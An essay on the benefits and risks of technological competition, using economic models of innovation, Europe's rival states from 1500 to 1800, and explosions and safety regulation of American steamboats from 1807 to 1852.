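# Technological competition: long-term benefits and near-term risks

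## What competition is supposed to do, and how to tell whether it did

In technological competition, firms, laboratories, states or other parties try to develop or use a technology sooner or better than their rivals. Competition becomes a race when finishing first brings a large extra reward, such as a patent, a market or a military lead. Economists since Adam Smith have mostly approved of competition, while people who worry about dangerous technologies have mostly disapproved of it, at least when it becomes a race. Both groups have strong arguments, and those arguments are compatible.

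The argument for rivalry is that its products outlast the struggle. A firm that loses to a better product may close, but buyers still have the product and others can build on it. Economists call a benefit or harm that falls on people outside the competing parties a spillover, and on this view spillovers are the main reason to value competition. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) gave that year's economics prize to Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for work on growth through innovation. It credited two centuries of sustained growth with lifting vast numbers of people out of poverty. Aghion and Howitt shared half the prize for a mathematical model of "creative destruction", in which a better product enters the market and the companies selling the older one lose out. Mokyr's half has little to do with rivalry as such. It recognized his historical work on what made growth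 last: scientific explanations of why things work, and a society open to change.

The argument against competition is that it makes each party move faster and take more risk than they would all choose if they could decide together. Any party that stops to test loses ground to rivals that don't. Much of the damage falls on people who had no part in the decision. If the damage is permanent, later generations may not exist to benefit from the products.

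### Why rivals innovate

More competition may not produce more innovation. Research costs money up front, and if rivals immediately copy the result and drive its price down to the cost of making it, the inventor never earns that money back.

Schumpeter (1950), in *Creative Destruction*, a chapter of a book he first published in 1942, based a defense of large firms on this problem. He argued that the competition that matters comes from new products and methods, which threaten the existence of established firms and not just their profit margins. Even the threat of it affects a firm with no visible rival. But investing is risky when products and methods keep changing, so in his view firms need protection through patents, secrecy, long contracts, and sometimes practices that look like plain restriction of trade. He compared these restraints to brakes, which allow cars to travel faster. If entry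 into a new field were perfectly free, nobody might enter it. He acknowledged that a cartel covering the whole economy might "sabotage all progress", and he denied that he was making a case against regulation.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow replied in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) by comparing what a cost-cutting invention is worth to a secure monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. The monopolist gains only the increase over the profit it already earns, whereas the inventor has no earlier profit to subtract.

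For example, suppose buyers take 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns a profit of 400. If an invention cuts the cost to 10, the monopolist's best price falls to 55, and it sells 45 units and earns 2,025, so the invention is worth 1,625 to it. An inventor who charges a competitive industry a royalty of 45 per unit collects the whole 2,025. If the invention cuts the cost only to 50, the monopolist gains 225 and the inventor gains 400. Arrow proved that, under his assumptions, the inventor always gains more.

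Arrow's conclusion that competition gives a stronger incentive to invent than monopoly depends on his assumptions. He set aside the difficulty of preventing copying, and he conceded that a monopoly might do better if it could keep more of an invention's value. He also assumed that no rival could enter the monopolist's market. If a rival could enter, the monopolist can have the stronger incentive, because two firms sharing a market usually earn less in total than one firm alone. The monopolist may therefore be willing to spend more to keep the rival out than the rival would spend to get in.

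Shapiro (2012) argues in *Competition and Innovation* that Arrow and Schumpeter were never really opposed. A firm innovates when a better product would win it profitable sales it does not already have, which is Arrow's point, and when it can keep enough of the proceeds, which is Schumpeter's. That seems right, and it shifts the argument from the amount of competition to what the winner gets and what it had before.

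Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, tried to measure where the balance lies. They studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, weighting each by how often later patents cited it. They measured competition as one minus the Lerner index, which is roughly profit as a share of sales, so a competition score of 1 means that price equals cost. Patenting follows an inverted U: it rises with competition, peaks near 0.95 (a margin of about 5 percent) and then falls. The median industry was close to the peak, so many industries lay on either side.

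Innovation can change how competitive an industry is, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition caused by policy: the Thatcher government's privatizations, the European single market and rulings by the British monopolies commission. The curve kept its shape. It also appeared when they used research spending instead of patents, though that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

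Their explanation is a model of industries with two firms each. The firms are either level with each other or one step apart, and a firm that has fallen behind can catch up by research or, at some rate h, by copying for free. Write π for the leader's profit and Δ for the strength of competition, which runs from ½, where level firms collude fully, to 1, where they cannot collude at all. (The model has no discounting of future profits.) Each of two level firms then does research at the rate

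n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

and a firm that is behind does research at the rate

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀.

As competition (Δ) rises, level firms innovate more (n₀ rises) to escape the squeeze on their profits. Lagging firms innovate less (n₋₁ falls), because catching up would only make them level in a market where level firms now earn little. Competition also changes how much time industries spend in each condition. Firms are mostly level when competition is weak, so a bit more of it increases innovation. When competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to chase it, so more competition reduces innovation. The model also implies that technology gaps between firms should be wider in more competitive industries, and the British data support this.

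*Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) concludes that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well" and that the relationship between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so this is not a disinterested verdict. The review lists supporting studies from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, but a study of American data found a negative relationship and a study of Spanish data found a positive one. A reanalysis of the original study found a positive relationship before 1982 and none afterward. Evidence from antitrust policy is thin and mixed. One study cited in the review found much more innovation after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. Another found that members of American cartels innovated more while the cartel ran than after prosecutors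 had ended it, perhaps because they had more cash.

Shapiro objects to the 2005 model's use of the word "competition". He argues that more competition in the model amounts to more complete imitation, which unsurprisingly discourages inventors. Profit margins are also a poor measure of competition, since a firm that has just won by innovating will have high ones. The British data are of limited use for judging races because they measure rivalry in selling products, which need not involve a large prize for being first, and patent counts don't record who was harmed.

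### Why rivals rush

The case against racing is that each competitor keeps the whole gain from being first but bears only part of the shared harm.

Suppose two firms are competing for a prize worth 100. If both run a slow safety test, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50. A firm that skips the test while its rival runs it wins three times in four. Each skipped test also causes expected damage of 60, of which 10 falls on each firm and 40 on outsiders. A firm that skips alone expects 75 − 10 = 65, which is more than 50. If its rival skips, the firm expects 25 − 10 = 15 from testing and 50 − 20 = 30 from skipping. Skipping is therefore better for each firm whatever the other does, so both skip. The prize is still worth 100, but each firm now expects 30 instead of the 50 it would have expected had both tested, and outsiders bear expected damage of 80.

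Both firms would gain from a rule that limits speed or risk for every competitor. A rule that bound only one firm would let the other win the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews formal models of AI races, which apply the same reasoning to AI developers.

The argument holds only under two conditions. First, moving faster has to mean taking less care, which isn't always so, because a firm whose product fails may lose the race as well as hurt its customers. Second, the harm has to fall mostly on other people. If the law made each firm pay for all the damage it caused, the only firm to skip the test would earn 75 − 60 = 15, and neither firm would skip it. Such liability works for burst pipes and bad brakes, but much less well for a disaster whose damage exceeds the firm's assets, and not at all for one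 that leaves nobody to sue.

### Compared with what?

People who argue about racing often have different alternatives in mind.

The economists above mostly compared competition with monopoly. Their evidence suggests that one protected firm would usually have done worse than several competing ones, though this depends on how much competition those firms faced.

A coordinated effort is another alternative to competition, and a monopoly is a poor proxy for it. Arrow favored trying many approaches at once in the early stages of research, when nobody knows which will work, and dropping the poor ones as results came in. Competition can produce many attempts, but each decision about what to try next should draw on everything learned so far, and rivals who profit from secrecy will not share what they learn. Arrow also argued that private firms spend too little on research because it is risky and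 because others capture much of the benefit. He therefore favored funding by governments or other bodies that do not need a profit. He admitted that someone would have to decide how much to spend, and that governments may avoid risky projects and centralize too much.

Coordination can also include a contest, with one buyer setting the terms and companies competing to meet them. C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave an example in his comment on Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps would describe the aircraft it wanted, companies would build prototypes with their own money, and the Corps would fly them against each other at Dayton. The winner got a production contract, and the other companies lost what they had spent.

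Another comparison is between developing technology and staying at the present level indefinitely. Most people who praise technology are making this comparison. Staying at the present level isn't safe if a risky technology already exists, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

The most common mistake in debates about technological competition is to credit a race with all the benefits of the technology it produces. Suppose rival laboratories deliver a vaccine in five years and a shared program would have delivered the same vaccine in seven. The vaccine may save millions of lives over a century, but the race gets credit only for the lives saved in those two years, minus any harm caused by the hurry. Shapiro similarly argues that a firm contributes only the earlier arrival of a product if others would have developed it independently. Two years can still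 matter a great deal, and sometimes nobody else would have developed the technology, in which case the race deserves full credit.

### Risk over time

Some of the later arguments depend on how risk accumulates, which a house with bad wiring can illustrate. If the wiring has a 2 percent chance of starting a fire in any year, given that it has not started one yet, its hazard rate is 2 percent per year. Adding up the hazard rate over ten years gives a cumulative risk of 0.2, which leaves roughly an 82 percent chance of no fire. A higher cumulative risk means a lower chance of getting through the whole period without a fire.

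Living with the old wiring is a state risk, which lasts as long as the situation does. Replacing it carries a transition risk, which comes from making the change. If the electrician has a 3 percent chance of setting the house on fire and the new wiring is perfectly safe, keeping the old wiring is safer for someone moving out in a year but much more dangerous for someone staying ten. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), which takes the distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligent AI as an example of a transition risk. Either could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

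Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. If an inspector is coming next month and may find that only one circuit is faulty, waiting a month adds less than 0.2 percent to the risk of fire and could save tearing out every wall. Schumpeter applied the same reasoning to factories. A new machine is usually one of a series of improvements, so a sensible firm often waits to see what comes next before buying, which can look to outsiders like an attempt to stifle progress. A pause, meaning a temporary and reversible halt to some line of development, likewise gives people time to learn more before they choose. Its drawbacks are any harm that existing dangers do in the meantime and the delay in benefits.

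### Four questions for any race

Judging a particular race means asking:

1. What did people gain?
2. What did the competitors put at risk, and who bore that risk?
3. Could anyone reverse the harm?
4. What is the counterfactual? That is, what would have happened without the competition, under a slower effort, a shared one or a monopoly?

Gains and losses are often on record. Reversibility takes more judgment, since a company can rebuild a factory and compensate its neighbors, but nobody can bring back the dead or compensate them. The counterfactual is the hardest to establish. "We know what has happened in each historical case," Schumpeter wrote, but we have only "a very imperfect idea" of what might have happened otherwise. Near-simultaneous inventions provide some evidence. If three inventors were within a year of the same device, removing any one of them would probably have delayed it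 by a year at most, but removing the prize that all three were chasing might have prevented its invention.

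## Rival states in Europe, 1500 to 1800

The broadest historical argument for competition is that western Europe grew rich because no single power ruled it. Europe, which later became the first region to industrialize, had dozens of kingdoms, republics and principalities between 1500 and 1800. They fought and traded with one another and hired away one another's experts, while a single dynasty ruled China for most of that time.

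People who credit Europe's political division for its technological progress point to two mechanisms. The first is that a thinker or inventor silenced by one ruler could move to another's territory. The second is the arms race, in which a ruler had to improve his army or lose to a neighbor who did. The first mechanism requires many states but not many wars, so evidence for it does not show that arms races also helped.

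### Somewhere else to go

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made an early version of the argument in 1742. In *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences*, he wrote that nothing favors learning more than "a number of neighbouring and independent states, connected together by commerce and policy." He thought emulation between neighbors was an obvious source of improvement, but he put more weight on the limits that small territories place on power. He argued that news of oppression spreads quickly in a small country, while the ruler of a large one can oppress a distant province without the rest noticing. Each province of a large country is also afraid to revolt because it does not know what the others will do.

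Hume also thought that borders limit the power of reputation. The French were strongly attached to Descartes's philosophy until critics in other nations found its weak points, and foreigners gave Newton's theory its severest scrutiny. China had one language and one law, so the authority of Confucius spread across the empire, and later generations did not dare dispute it.

Hume was explaining the growth of learning, not of income. He warned that so few people pursue science that chance must account for much of its history. In a later essay, *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, he extended the point to the economy, arguing that emulation among rival nations keeps industry alive in all of them.

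Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has built the fullest modern version of the argument. *David Hume, Immanuel Kant and the Economic Development of Europe* (Mokyr, 2005) traces Europe's nineteenth-century growth to the Enlightenment, and the Enlightenment to a fairly free market in ideas that political division had helped to create. His later book *A Culture of Growth* develops the argument. Thinkers who met resistance in one country could seek sanctuary in another, and courts competed to host the best of them, as Times Higher Education's review of the book explains. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes fled to Paris in 1640, wrote *Leviathan* there, and fled back to England after offending both the clergy and his fellow exiles. Denis Papin, a French Protestant who could not safely go home, published a design for a steam-driven piston in 1690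 while teaching in the German town of Marburg.

In Persaud's *An interview with Joel Mokyr, author of A Culture of Growth*, Mokyr says he thinks political division was not enough, and he gives equal weight to the Republic of Letters, the network of correspondence and publications that connected scholars across Europe. Through this network, an author in a small state could reach readers in all the others. It also gave scholars a reason to share their results, because courts looking for a famous mathematician had to judge by reputation, and mathematicians earned their reputations by publishing. Rivalry between courts therefore rewarded openness, whereas rivalry between firms or armies often rewards secrecy. Much of what Mokyr admires in early modern Europe was cooperation between people whose governments were at war.

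When people can take a rejected idea to a rival state, no single ruler can stop it, even if it is harmful. China's government ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and no rival Chinese court existed to continue them. Columbus took his plan to Portugal, which refused it, and then to Spain, which eventually paid for it. Historians often tell this story in praise of divided Europe, but Spain's decision was a catastrophe for the people already living in the Americas.

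The historian Walter Scheidel goes further than Mokyr in his book *Escape from Rome* (2019), arguing that the Roman Empire contributed most to modern growth by falling and never returning. Heller's *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle* quotes him calling "competitive fragmentation of power" the one essential condition for the first breakthroughs. This fragmentation includes divisions within each society, between state and church, rulers and lords, or cities and magnates. On this view, a merchant or a heretic might find protection without crossing a border.

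### A tournament between kings

War was common almost everywhere before modern times, so fighting alone cannot explain why Europeans became unusually good at it. According to Scheidel's (2017) review of *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, the book's author, economic historian Philip Hoffman, set out to solve this puzzle. Hoffman argues that European rulers were in a tournament, a contest in which the winner takes a prize and the losers get nothing.

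The prize was glory and the revenue of conquered land. To compete for it, a ruler raised taxes and bought military effort: soldiers, ships, guns, training. Suppose two rulers want a prize worth P. The first buys z₁ units of effort at a cost of c₁ each, the second buys z₂ at c₂ each, and each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. The first ruler then expects

P × z₁ / (z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁

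and the second expects the same with the subscripts exchanged. When each does the best he can against the other, their total effort is P / (c₁ + c₂).

If the prize is 100 and both rulers have a unit cost of 1, total effort is 50, so each spends 25. Each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50, so his expected net gain is 25. If one of them spent 30 instead, his chance would rise to about 55 percent, but his expected gain would fall to 24.5. If he spent 20, it would fall to 24.4. Neither therefore has a reason to change his spending, and together they spend half the value of the prize.

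The rulers would do better if they agreed to spend 5 each, because each would then expect 45. But a ruler who broke the agreement and spent 17 would expect about 60, and there was no authority above kings to stop him.

Rulers who learn from fighting turn this waste into technical progress. More effort gives them more chances to discover a better gun or a better way to drill troops. After each war the losers copy the winner, so the next war starts with better technology. In the model this makes each unit of effort cheaper, but it doesn't save the rulers any money. If the unit cost falls from 1 to 0.5 for both, each buys 50 units instead of 25, so each still spends 25 and still expects to gain 25. The improvement only makes the war bigger, and any lasting benefit has to come from outside the contest, through conquests elsewhere or spillovers to civilians.

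In the model, a tournament can also fail to start. Suppose the second ruler faces stronger resistance to taxes, so that a unit of effort costs him 3. Total effort falls to 25, his chance of winning falls to one in four, and his expected gain is only 6.25. If he must first spend more than that to build an army and a tax system, he stays out, and neither side learns anything.

Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, applies this reasoning to other regions. Indian states in the eighteenth century fought each other, but raising and centralizing taxes was politically too difficult. In Japan, the Tokugawa shogunate defeated its rivals and ended the contest. China's main enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were of little use, so Chinese armies learned little about gunpowder from fighting them. Europe's major kings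 were raised to want glory in war and faced little personal risk if they lost, while others bore most of the burden.

### The price of a gun

If the tournament worked as Hoffman describes, weapons should have become cheaper to make. To test this, he collected prices of cannon, handguns and gunpowder from English, French and German records and checked whether they fell faster than the cost of the labor, metal, wood and capital used to make them. If many small gunmakers compete and anyone can enter the trade, prices stay close to costs, so a faster fall in prices means that gunmakers were producing more from the same inputs, which economists call growth in total factor productivity.

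| Weapon | Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6% |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1% |
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4% |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6% |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% |

Productivity grew by 0.1 percent a year or less in most pre-industrial economies, and by only 0.1 to 0.35 percent in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. In French cannon making it grew by 0.6 percent a year, so a cannon in 1785 cost about a seventh of what it had in 1463, relative to the cost of its inputs. Part of that saving came from replacing bronze with cast iron. The estimated growth for French muskets can't be distinguished from zero, but it leaves out the improvement from switching to the flintlock. Hoffman also compared the weapons with spades and nails, which smiths made from similar materials, and found productivity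 growth of 0.3 to 2.4 percent a year.

Early Frankfurt handguns had the fastest growth, at 3 percent a year between 1399 and 1431. Metalworkers there were learning to use less copper, which must have been risky, because early guns often blew up and maimed the men firing them.

Prices do not reflect improvements in how armies used their guns. In the French army, successful shots per infantryman rose from 0.2 a minute around 1600 to 2 a minute in 1750. The flintlock accounted for only about 13 percent of the increase. Simpler devices contributed more. Ramrods and paper cartridges sped up loading, and bayonets let a musketeer do the work of a pikeman.

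The evidence comparing Europe with Asia is much thinner. Relative to food prices, two Chinese musket prices from 1619 and 1630 are three to nine times higher than French and English ones, and one of them may be for a special weapon. Hoffman relies more on the direction of trade. European gunfounders and officers sold their skills across Asia, while Asians seldom sold theirs in Europe. In the 1570s, Venetian founders judged that the cannon captured from the Ottomans at the battle of Lepanto were fit only for melting down. There is good evidence that Europe's military technology improved quickly for centuries, and indirect but fairly convincing evidence that it improved faster than everyone else's.

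### Why nobody united Europe

Europe's political division can explain its wealth only if something other than wealth kept it divided. Hume attributed the division to seas, rivers and mountains, which he said break up Europe more than any other part of the world. Jared Diamond revived the idea in 1997, and critics replied that China is also mountainous.

*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) used a simulation to test whether geography could explain Europe's political division. The map was divided into small cells with their real terrain and farmland, and each cell started as an independent state. Neighboring states then fought, richer ones tended to win, and rough ground made conquest harder. In the simulation, China tended to unite and Europe tended to stay divided.

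Terrain alone was enough to produce this result, but it was not necessary. Differences in land productivity also produced it, chiefly because northern China has one large, fertile core. Whoever won that core had the resources to conquer the rest, whereas Europe's good farmland lies in several separate areas. Scheidel considers the steppe more important. Nomad cavalry gave northern China a reason to maintain a large state, and sometimes conquered the region, but seldom reached western Europe.

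These explanations make it unlikely that wealth caused the division, but they do not show that the division caused the wealth, because the same geography could have helped Europe in other ways. For example, a broken coastline makes shipping cheap.

China was also divided at times. The Song dynasty, which ruled from 960 to 1279, during one of the most inventive periods in Chinese history, shared the region with powerful rival states, and the wars between them did much to develop gunpowder weapons. This counts in favor of the claim.

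### Other divided regions, and a long wait

Many divided regions did not industrialize. Hoffman himself mentions Southeast Asia in the eighteenth century and Latin America in the nineteenth as places with military rivalry but little military innovation. Italy was divided, rich and full of talent in 1500, but it industrialized late.

The timing also makes it harder to credit political division for industrialization. Europe had been divided for some 1,300 years, since the western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, when industrialization began in Britain in the eighteenth. Britain also had its own advantages, including cheap coal and a sea that kept foreign armies out.

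Defenders reply that division was necessary but not sufficient. Mokyr adds the Republic of Letters as a condition, which itself needed printing and a common scholarly language. Hoffman adds that rulers had to be able to raise taxes at little political risk and that the technology had to have room to improve. A single empire might have blocked Britain's success, but in a divided continent one success was enough because other states could copy it. Belgium, France and the German states did so within decades.

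This is reasonable, but each added condition makes the theory harder to test, since there is only one Europe for it to explain. The claim about escape is the best supported, because it describes a specific process that can be seen in the careers of people like Hobbes and Papin. Nobody knows how much later the Industrial Revolution would have come to a united Europe, or whether it would have come at all.

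The case that arms races made Europe rich is much weaker, and two of the scholars most often cited for the benefits of rivalry doubt it. Hoffman reports Mokyr's view that warfare did not spur technical change in the civilian economy. Hoffman concludes that war damage outweighed the military sector's productivity gains, and he asks whether that sector delayed growth by drawing talent and money into destruction. France spent 3 to 7 percent of its national income on its military in 1752, a year of peace.

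War and preparation for it did produce some civilian benefits. The English ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a machine for boring cannon in 1774 and soon built a related one that cut accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines. Navies protected trade, and war loans helped create financial markets. But western Europe industrialized rapidly after 1815, during a century of relative peace when it was still divided into rival states. Many other things changed after 1815, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the view that Europe gained from having many governments and lost from their wars.

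### The dead

The Thirty Years' War, fought mostly in Germany from 1618 to 1648, killed an estimated 4.5 million to 8 million people. Most of the dead were civilians, and hunger and disease killed far more people than battle did. The wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, from 1792 to 1815, killed several million more.

In a 2017 essay (reposted by the Japanese blogger himaginary, 2017), Mokyr accepts that competition between states had large costs, including "almost incessant warfare", but thinks the benefits may have been larger in the long run. Defenders of competing states can add that unity did not guarantee peace. The collapse of China's Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century may have killed as many as 25 million people, though that figure is very rough. An empire may fight fewer wars than a system of rival states and still lose as many people when it breaks down.

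The record of European competition looks worse when it includes the people Europeans conquered. Hoffman uses an estimate that Europeans had taken about 35 percent of the globe by 1800. Tens of millions of people died in the Americas, most of them from disease. Hoffman points out that Chinese or Japanese invaders would have carried the same diseases, so disease cannot explain why the invaders were European. He attributes this partly to guns and ships developed in European wars. European ships also carried some 12.5 million enslaved Africans toward the Americas between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, and nearly 2 million of them died on the crossing.

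Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe*, an account of Hoffman's work, links centuries of foreign rule to lasting poverty and slow growth in many former colonies. Europe's rulers had never asked the people they colonized whether the contest was worth it. People in the former colonies eventually gained access to vaccines, electricity and other products of industrial growth, but often generations after Europeans did.

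## Steamboats on American rivers, 1807 to 1852

Steamboats on American rivers are a smaller case than Europe's rival states, but the data are much better. Private owners competed for freight and passengers, and a fast boat was good for business. Historians have estimated both how much cheaper transport became and how many people died in boiler explosions.

### The end of a monopoly

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson River in 1807. The New York legislature gave him and his backer, Robert Livingston, a monopoly on steam navigation in the state's waters. Aaron Ogden bought a license from them and obtained an injunction against Thomas Gibbons, who had refused to buy one. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), the Supreme Court ended the monopoly because it conflicted with Congress's power over trade between states. Builders then rushed to build new boats,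 and more boats blew up, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The same ruling gave Congress the authority it later used to regulate boilers.

The ruling mattered less on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries). Fulton and Livingston had a similar grant at New Orleans, but rivals defied it, and a federal court declined to enforce it in 1817. Around that time the steamboat *Washington* went from Louisville to New Orleans and back in 45 days. According to Hall's *The West* (1848), the trip convinced the public that steam could work on these rivers. By 1848 a boat had made the upstream half of that trip in less than six days, where crews poling a boat had needed months.

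Cain, in *Western river steamboating-total factor productivity and relative input-output prices*, gives an index of how much steamboats produced from the same inputs. It rose from 17 in 1817 to 40 in 1825, 75 in 1835 and 120 in 1855. That is about 5 percent a year for 38 years, compared with 0.6 percent for French cannon makers. This growth supports the description in the title of Mak and Walton's (1972) *Steamboats and the Great Productivity Surge In River Transportation*. Growth was fastest before 1825, at about 11 percent a year, so *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) can't explain most of it.

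Competition probably did more to lower prices. Cain's second index compares the cost of the boats' inputs with the price of carrying goods and people. Both indexes tripled between 1825 and 1855, so owners passed nearly all their savings on to customers. A monopolist could have adopted the same improvements and kept more of the savings.

Entering the steamboat business was expensive. *Quantitative and Qualitative Evidence in the Weaving of Business and Economic History* (Atack 1999) examines 46 boats that a census official found at Louisville in 1850. The least expensive had cost $6,000, more than the capital of 85 percent of American manufacturing businesses, and the most expensive had cost $56,000. One captain estimated that a boat lost 24 percent of its original cost to wear in each of its first two years. More than half of the 46 boats ended in accidents, on average after less than 22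 months in service. Owners who expected to lose a boat that soon had little reason to pay for a durable boiler.

### Why boilers burst

Eastern steamboats mostly used engines that worked at 4 to 8 pounds of steam pressure per square inch. A condenser turned the used steam back into water, which left a partial vacuum that helped move the piston. Western engines had no condenser and relied on pressure alone, at first 50 to 125 pounds and by the mid-1850s sometimes more than 200. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) explains that they prevailed because they were light enough for shallow rivers, powerful enough for strong currents, cheap, and easy to repair. They wasted fuel, but wood was plentiful.

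The danger follows from the shape of the boiler, which was a long iron cylinder. The stress in its wall is

pressure × radius / thickness.

A standard western boiler was 42 inches in diameter, with plates a quarter of an inch thick. At a steam pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, the stress on the plates was 110 × 21 / 0.25 = 9,240 pounds per square inch, and at 200 pounds it was 16,800. Good wrought iron could bear around 50,000 when cold, but a riveted seam was only about half as strong as the plate. A sound boiler therefore had some margin, but bad iron or corroded seams might eliminate it.

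Heat could also remove the safety margin. Hot gas from the fire passed through the boiler in large tubes called flues, and the surrounding water kept the tubes from overheating. Western boats typically carried only an inch of water above the flues, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. If the water fell below the flues, the iron could become red-hot and give way.

Most boiler explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main engine, so they stopped when the boat did, while the fires kept burning. Passengers crowding to one side could tilt the boat and drain water from the higher boilers into the lower ones. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) point out in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that crews kept up steam anyway because raising it again at every stop took time.

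Racing gave captains another reason to overwork their boilers, and passengers often encouraged the races. Bernhardt cites an 1830 report of a captain who jumped on his safety valve, the device that releases excess steam, and swore to beat a rival boat or blow up. But captains also needed bursts of power to avoid being swept onto rocks, so some would have run their boilers dangerously hard even without rivals. Langlois and colleagues call racing a "legendary but perhaps debatable" cause of explosions.

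### The *Moselle*

The *Moselle* was a new steamboat known for its speed. On April 21, 1838, The Cincinnati Chronicle's *Steam Boat Moselle* praised its 72-hour run from St. Louis as the quickest the paper had noticed on the western rivers. Four days later, Captain Perin left the Cincinnati wharf and went about a mile and a half upstream to collect more passengers. While they boarded, he held in all the steam he could make. According to Howe's nineteenth-century account, *Steamboat Moselle*, he wanted to show off the boat's speed along the city's waterfront and overtake another boat. The boilers exploded as the *Moselle* pulled away.

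Ohio Memory's *The Steamboat Moselle Disaster* gives estimates of 85 to 150 dead. OhioPix's *Explosion of the Moselle* notes that most of the passengers were emigrants, many of them German or Irish. They had no practical way to judge whether the boilers were safe, and a reputation for speed was not evidence of safety.

Estimates of deaths from steamboat explosions in the United States between about 1816 and 1848 range from 2,221 (the economist David Denault) to about 3,270 (the historian Louis Hunter). Almost four-fifths of the deaths Denault counted occurred on the western rivers. Collisions and snags, which are sunken trees, were also dangers. About 40 percent of the boats built before 1849 were lost, most of them to snags. The worst accident listed in an 1840 report by the Senate Committee on Commerce was an 1837 collision that killed about 300 people aboard the *Monmouth*, mostly Creek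 people whom the government was forcing west.

### Rivalry or ignorance?

In 1830 even experts disagreed about why boilers exploded. Some thought the water split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen blew up. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. The institute's members built test boilers, including one made of glass, and blew up others in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one. They also found that injecting water into overheated steam lowered the pressure, though many engineers believed it caused explosions.

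The findings spread slowly. Outside the institute's journal, the report appeared in only 500 copies, and some river engineers had served apprenticeships of just three months. In 1840, four years after the report, the Senate committee still repeated the theory about overheated steam. The findings probably spread faster after 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the research.

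British steamboats also carried paying passengers, but they used low-pressure engines. The Senate committee counted 23 explosions and 77 deaths in Britain, compared with 103 explosions and 886 deaths in the United States, which had perhaps a quarter more boats. Both counts were incomplete, but they suggest that the engines and the rivers mattered as well as the rivalry. The committee thought it was settled that high-pressure boilers usually killed more people when they failed, but not which type of boiler failed more often.

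Nobody has worked out how many of the deaths were due to competition and how many to ignorance, and perhaps nobody could, because the two worked together. Competition gave captains a reason to keep up steam at a landing, and they didn't know how close they were to an explosion. But the explosion rate fell for decades while the number of boats grew, so ignorance and crude equipment probably contributed more than competition did.

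### Two laws

The *Moselle* disaster prompted the House of Representatives to act, and in July 1838 Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, the first federal safety regulation of private industry. In 1852 Congress replaced the inspection system for passenger steamers with a much stricter one.

| | 1838 law | 1852 law |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Local judges appointed them, and owners paid them $5 per inspection | Federal boards, under nine salaried supervisors |
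| Boilers | Examination every six months, with no set test | Yearly pressure test, and a 110-pound limit for a standard new boiler |
| Iron | No rule | Stamped plates of approved quality |
| Engineers | "Experienced and skilful", but no license | Yearly license, which inspectors could revoke |
| Water at landings | No rule, but crews had to open the safety valve | Ample supply, moving or not |
| Explosions in court | Presumption of negligence | No presumption |

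The most important change was the pressure test. Inspectors filled the boiler with cold water and pumped it to one and a half times the working pressure. A weak boiler would leak or split without exploding, because water, unlike steam, hardly expands when the pressure drops.

Under the 1838 law, inspectors depended on boat owners for their fees, and the Senate committee found that some inspectors had certified boats without going aboard. The rule about safety valves may even have made landings more dangerous, because the committee warned that letting out steam without pumping in water would expose the flues sooner. The law also relied on lawsuits, but few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

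Owners had mixed feelings about regulation. Many in the West wanted a better inspection system, and some pressed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have stopped owners from undercutting one another by hiring unqualified men. If so, this common rule helped competing owners as well as their customers.

### What made the boats safer

Langlois and colleagues estimated how far passengers and crew traveled on the western rivers each year, and how many explosions and deaths there were per mile. Multiplying their rates by their mileage gives these totals:

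| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 25 |
| 1839–1852 | 151 | 1,557 | 9 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 3 |

A traveler's chance of dying in an explosion on the roughly 1,400-mile trip between New Orleans and Louisville fell from about 1 in 3,000 in the 1830s to 1 in 26,000 after 1852. Explosions remained as deadly as before, killing about 12 people each. Hall wrote in 1848 that explosions had become rare. They had become less frequent per mile traveled, but 17 boats blew up that year, killing 129 people.

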